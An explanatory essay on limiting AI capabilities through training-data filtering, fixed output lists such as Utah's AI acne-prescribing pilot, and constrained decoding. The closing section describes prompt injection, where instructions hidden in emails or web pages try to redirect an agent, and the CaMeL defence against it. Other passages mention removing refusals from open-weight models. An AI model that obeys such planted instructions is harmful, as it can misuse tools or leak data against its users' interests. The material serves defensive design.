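Filtering a model's training data keeps facts out of the model, but the model can still understand those facts when they appear in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. A chatbot with a search tool could find such a passage by itself.

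The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases, because somebody who can find the passage can also read it. That is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so when a capable model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner. Prompts can also now be very long. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises room for a million tokens, enough for several books.

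Circuit breakers stopped the models from using the supplied passage, although they were not very resistant to further training. Each method covers a weakness of the other, and the researchers recommend using both, though no combination they tried withstood every attack.

This weakness can be useful to a provider that keeps its model on its own servers. The provider could give vetted scientists a version with access to a database on the removed subject, and give everyone else a version without that access.

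### Dropping words instead of documents

A filter that drops whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text or let many sentences from the unwanted domain through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents in their web collection as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical words, and only 23% contained none.

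They instead filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The driver needed a skin graft, and the team rebuilt the gearbox overnight", and the filter marks "skin graft" as medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the document | Nothing | Nothing |
| Masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "skin graft" |
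| Removal | The sentence with placeholders for "skin graft" | Every word except "skin graft" |

In ordinary training, the loss adds up how badly the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Masking multiplies each token's share by a switch:

L = −Σ m_t × log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Training therefore does not reward the model for predicting medical tokens. The model can still learn something about them, because it uses them as context to predict later tokens. Removing medical tokens from the text prevents this but leaves gaps.

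Rathi and Radford first had to label the medical tokens, because no large collection with such labels existed. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which a published tool splits into thousands of features. Of these, 600 concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600, or if it activated one and was next to a token that already counted as medical. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only one word is a medical term.

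A smaller classifier then learned from these labels and labeled the rest of the training text. It used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security.

### How much slower the models learned medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They express the effect of a filter as a slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

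Training the largest model with document filtering took about 30 times as much computation as an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. With token removal, it took more than 7,000 times as much.

The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so training computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document filter left a model of 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model of 330 million. Token removal left it about as good as an unfiltered model of about 22 million. That is smaller than any model in their main series, so the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending a trend line and is probably less exact than it looks.

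Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Larger models trained on more unfiltered text learn much more medicine, while filtered text leaves them little medicine to learn from. The trend is encouraging for developers of large models, but it may not continue. The researchers warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones they tested.

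The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did as well as the unfiltered model on other sciences and the humanities. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the field closest to medicine. In a separate comparison, it harmed biology less than document filtering did when both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount.

As in *Deep Ignorance*, the choice of target helped the filter, because the researchers defined medicine mostly by what the exams cover. Their definition includes neurology, virology and human physiology but excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. The scores close to guessing therefore show that the filter removed what the exams test. A company that wanted its chatbot to know nothing about health would have to filter out more topics, and the chatbot would lose more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

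Adding even a few random errors to the labels also made filtering much less effective. The classifier disagreed with the original labels for about 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

### A model that doesn't know what it doesn't know

A filtered model may still answer questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to chat, then asked them common health questions. One model trained with medical tokens masked wrote that botulism, a poisoning usually caught from food, comes from bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, another model wrote about air temperature.

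Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. A wrong answer is as useless as a refusal to someone planning an attack, but it is worse for a worried patient, because a refusal at least sends the patient elsewhere.

Token removal makes it easier for a developer to add refusals afterwards. After the same refusal training, the largest model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

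The researchers think a model trained with token removal only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. The evidence is that small filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore get such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably couldn't get it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer "I don't know" to questions about another.

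### A genome model without human viruses

The developers of Evo 2 used filtering and released the model to the public. Evo 2 reads and writes DNA much as a language model reads and writes text. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the model learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. NVIDIA lists two sizes, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters.

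Evo 2's training data covers all domains of life and the viruses that infect bacteria. It leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants). Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* explains that the purpose was to reduce misuse.

Filtering genomes was much easier than removing medicine from web pages. A genome is usually labelled with its species, so the developers could exclude a whole category without using keywords to guess what each document was about. They also didn't have to remove unrelated material, such as the document about the cancelled basketball tournament.

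The excluded category still includes many more viruses than the dangerous ones. Most viruses of plants and animals can't infect people, and much research on human viruses aims at vaccines and treatments. Evo 2 is less useful to researchers in those fields than to those who study bacteria.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill that came back

Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove from training data than a list of viruses. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new version of its open-weight model Kimi K3. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do.

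Moonshot measured the effect with a test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new model gained about 48 points over Kimi K3 without the cyberattack material and would have gained about 57 with it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

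General ability probably explains much of the rest. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the program does with unexpected input and test its idea. A programmer who fixes a bug does almost the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro is very good at such work and scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model that can program this well can do much of what hacking requires by using skills that no developer would remove, because customers want them. Medicine is different, since a model can't work out how people catch botulism by reasoning about other subjects.

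O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking seems to fall between the two. It requires some specific facts about software, but much of it uses abilities that the model needs for other work.

The timing of the removal may also matter. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training, which included much more practice on tasks in hundreds of domains. If Moonshot removed the material only from this later stage, the base model had already learned whatever Kimi K3 knew about attacks. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Without a version of Kimi filtered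 from the beginning, it is impossible to tell how much of the 81% comes from general ability and how much from older training data.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and the released version scored below a model that attackers could already get from DeepSeek. That meets Moonshot's stated aim, which was modest. Kimi K3 had solved only a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, yet it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, in an evaluation by the British and US governments that NIST published. The released version solves 81% of the tasks, so it is plainly still capable of hacking.

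### Open weights and the users who lose out

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models because people who download the weights can remove most other limits. They can run the model on their own computers without the guard classifier or system prompt, and can train away the refusals. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

Someone who wants to misuse an open model may not even need to remove its refusals. In the same government evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

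Missing knowledge is harder to get around, because a user has to put it back. Researchers who have tried to restore removed knowledge in language models and genome models have at least partly succeeded, though the effort required varied widely. Filtering the training data therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible, so it is a weaker safeguard than the design of the booking bot, which can return only available appointments.

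Filtering the training data also affects every user alike. A doctor who downloads a model trained without medical knowledge gets the same nonsensical answers about botulism as anyone else, and a company testing its own network gets no more help with hacking than a criminal does. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology filter after launch, but the developer of an open model would have to train and release another version to restore the missing knowledge.

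Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users, such as doctors, a complete one. The developer could make the complete model at a fairly low cost by teaching the removed subject to a copy of the filtered model near the end of training. This option suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because publishing the weights of the complete model for doctors would also give it to everyone else.

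## An AI prescriber that can choose only from a fixed list

A fixed list of outputs limits what a model can give the user, as with the booking bot that can return only free appointments. Unlike removing knowledge, it doesn't limit what the model can work out. Since 5 October 2026, an AI in Utah has worked under this kind of limit with more at stake, prescribing acne treatments from a short list of skin products to adults who haven't seen a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the start-up Nolla Health sells the service from $4.99 a month.

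A patient fills in a medical history and photographs their face in different lighting. The AI identifies the acne, scores its severity and recommends one or more of eight approved treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, all of which are applied to the skin. Utah forbids the AI from ordering any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which works on severe acne but can cause serious birth defects.

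Before the AI can prescribe anything, the patient must pass a set of exclusion rules, or *hard stops*. The system must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has a known contraindication or organ impairment, or scores above 3.5 on a severity scale that runs up to 4.

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a one-year contract, makes an exception only for the services in Nolla's proposal. The contract also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, though Nolla can still warn its patients about such harm.

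### Three stages of review

Physicians check the AI's work heavily at first and then gradually less. Published accounts, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), disagree about the details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | TechSpot | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Doctors approve the first 100 prescriptions | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
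| 2 | Daily review afterwards, covering 500 patients | Weekly review afterwards, for the next 400 patients | Weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% | Monthly review of at least 10% |

The state's version deserves the most weight, since the state enforces the contract. It also makes each step conditional on results. To leave stage 1, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". One hundred patients can't supply hundreds of cases unless the state counts repeat prescriptions or earlier tests. (Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentions more than 10,000 test cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.)

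A record of no missed hard stops is also weak evidence of reliability if few patients should have triggered one. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system with a 20% chance of missing each one would still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The state would learn more by counting the patients who should have triggered a hard stop than by counting all patients.

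The monthly sample has a similar weakness. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are badly wrong, a random 10% sample will contain none of the five about 59% of the time. However, the state also requires Nolla to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which stops autonomous prescribing and brings back full physician review.

By Nolla's own figures, clinicians agreed with its AI in more than 96% of real cases. Agreement is a limited test, because if the reviewing physician sees the same photos and answers as the AI, anything the patient left out will mislead both.

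No results from the pilot itself seem to be public yet.

### What the list rules out

The AI can't prescribe a drug that isn't on its list. Isotretinoin and opioids aren't on it, so nobody can get them from the AI by rewording a request, however poorly the model understands medicine.

The fixed list does not help the AI choose the right entry. At 96% agreement, clinicians would object to about four recommendations in 100. But according to TechSpot, Nolla's chief executive told Bloomberg that the adverse effects of the eight treatments are limited to local irritation or dryness. If so, most wrong choices would lead to nothing worse than irritated or dry skin and some weeks of poor treatment. (This leaves out antibiotic resistance, which clindamycin can encourage when people use it alone.) The list therefore limits how harmful an error can be, but the number of errors depends on the model and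 its reviewers.

A missed diagnosis can do more harm than a poorly chosen cream. Rosacea can look like acne in a photo, and acne can be a sign of a hormonal disorder that a doctor would ask about. Every item on the list treats acne, so a patient with something else gets the wrong treatment unless the system detects the problem and refers the case to a doctor. Fadul reasonably argues that the app will give dermatologists more time to treat melanoma, but some patients learn about a suspicious mole only because they went to a dermatologist about something else.

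The hard stops depend on what patients report. A 17-year-old can enter a false age. A woman may not know that she is pregnant, and doctors usually avoid prescribing tretinoin, which is on the list, during pregnancy. Few people have much reason to lie to get an acne cream, but the same questionnaire would protect patients much less if the list included a more desirable drug.

The company already wants a longer list. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. He also said Nolla is exploring birth control. The case for letting an AI prescribe without prior review depends largely on these eight products being mild, so the state would have to make that case again for each addition.

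### The earlier programme for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its list is much longer, at 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But Doctronic's AI has less freedom than Nolla's, because it can only renew a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed to the same patient, and it can't change the dose. It also checks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, the Associated Press (2026) reports, so it doesn't rely only on the patient's word. If a patient takes one drug, the AI can only renew it or pass the request to a doctor.

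A drug that suited the patient last year may be wrong now. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The people who write the list can also make mistakes. The state has removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list, perhaps because butalbital, a sedative, can be habit-forming and flecainide, a heart drug, can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Until then, the AI could have renewed either drug while staying within its limits. Deleting a drug from the list does block it immediately and completely, though, unlike retraining a model to refuse it.

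About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and support in several languages.

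Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's own data. That is higher than Nolla's 96%, but renewals are an easier task. If doctors approve 98% of renewal requests, a program that approved everything would match them 98% of the time. The share of inappropriate requests that the AI catches would be a more useful measure.

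On 20 April, Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter strongly recommending that it suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and that the state refused to suspend the pilot.

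The objections may still have had some effect. The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state, and its members helped develop Nolla's pilot. The state has also tightened the rule for moving Doctronic beyond full physician review. The rule now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, so a good record with blood pressure drugs no longer counts as evidence about antidepressants.

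A fixed list can't settle other objections. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. The state says its pilots don't interfere with the agency's authority. A critic in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) asked whose interests guide the AI's decisions if a company that renews prescriptions also sells its services to insurers. An AI could favour the cheapest suitable drug every time and still stay within its list.

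### How to hold a language model to a list

The public descriptions of Nolla's system leave its inner workings unclear, but developers can impose the same limit on a language model with *constrained decoding*. Before picking each token, the software checks which ones would keep the answer on the list, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(v) = m(v) × p(v) / Σ m(u) × p(u)

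Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and m(v) is 1 if the list allows v at this point and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model can answer only "azelaic acid", "clindamycin" or "tretinoin", and for simplicity treat each option as one token. A patient sends a photo of a rash that isn't acne. The model detects this and gives the three treatments a combined probability of only, say, 6%.

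| Answer | Model alone | Three options | Three options and "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azelaic acid | 3% | 50% | 3.75% |
| Clindamycin | 2% | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| Tretinoin | 1% | 16.7% | 1.25% |
| None of these | 74% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Anything else | 20% | 0% | 0% |

With three options, the patient always gets a prescription, and the most likely one is a treatment to which the model gave a probability of 3%. A police search that always returns a fixed number of faces has the same fault when the culprit isn't in the database. Worse, rescaling the 3% to 50% hides the low probability from anyone who sees only the result. Adding "none of these" to the list solves the problem in this case, because the model then chooses it 92.5% of the time.

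The extra option can also send patients to a doctor unnecessarily. For a patient with ordinary acne, the model might give the three treatments a combined 90% and "none of these" 4%. If the software picks answers at random according to the rescaled probabilities, about 4% of such patients will be sent to a doctor without needing one, which is a small drawback for most medical uses.

In Utah's pilots, the "none of these" option is to hand the case to a person. The state requires companies to treat a handover as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from fewer handovers. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise leave the option on the list and train the model never to use it.

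A developer can also record how much probability the model gave to options outside the list. In the example it was 94%, which strongly suggests that the case is outside the tool's domain. The software could hand over every case above some limit, though someone would have to set that limit by testing.

Longer entries create a subtler problem, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the list contains "azelaic acid" and "topical retinoid" but not "topical steroid", and the model gives "topical steroid" a probability of 69%, "azelaic acid" 30% and "topical retinoid" 1%. The software allows the word "topical" because one entry begins with it, and the model writes that word 70% of the time. The software then blocks "steroid", which leaves "retinoid" as the only way to finish. The patient therefore gets the retinoid 70% of the time, although the model gave azelaic acid 30 times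 the probability. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion and proposes a way to correct it. With only eight entries, it is simpler to calculate the probability of each complete entry and compare them.

Developers use constrained decoding more often to enforce a format than to restrict answers to a fixed list. They might require an answer in JSON, a standard format for labelled fields that programs can read. This guarantees the answer's format but not its subject. If one of the fields accepts free text, a car dealer's bot can put a Python script in it and still produce valid JSON. The constraint keeps the bot within its intended domain only if every field has a fixed set of allowed values.

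### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that format restrictions made language models worse at reasoning. They compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON, on tasks that included school mathematics and joining the last letters of several words. Stricter formats generally reduced performance more. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a set of labels, strict formats hurt performance much less and sometimes improved it. Choosing one of eight creams is closer to classification than to those reasoning tasks, at least in the final step.

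A likely cause is the order of the output. In their results on the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time. A language model works out a problem partly by writing the steps down, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Kurt repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and argued that the original comparison had used poorly matched prompts. With better prompts, the constrained answers were one to four percentage points more accurate on all three tasks. Kurt's employer, dottxt, develops software for constrained decoding, so it had an interest in this result. Differences this small don't show that constraints help, but they are evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 10,000 real-world formats,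 also reports gains of up to 4% on reasoning tasks with constrained decoding. Some of its creators work on a competing constrained-decoding tool.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) partly reconcile these findings in *CRANE*. They argue that a format which permits only the final answer leaves a model without the room it needs for intermediate steps. Their method lets the model write freely while it reasons and constrains only the parts of the output that need it. The method raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points over other methods on difficult symbolic problems.

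So whether the model reasons before it answers probably matters more than the constraint itself. A prescriber built on a language model could reason freely about the patient's skin and then pick from the list. The provider would have to hide the reasoning from the patient, because otherwise it would be an open text channel again, and somebody could use it to get advice about isotretinoin. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Many current models already reason before they write a visible answer, which should make the loss smaller.

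### Agents with a fixed list of actions

An agent's most important outputs are actions, so its equivalent of a drug list is a list of permitted tools and of places where data may go. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built such a system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It protects against instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for the agent to read. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any call that would send it somewhere the rules don't allow. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.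 The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, not the truth of what the second model reports. If a hidden instruction makes that model summarise an email falsely, the user gets a false summary, just as a patient who misstates their symptoms gets a permitted but unsuitable cream.
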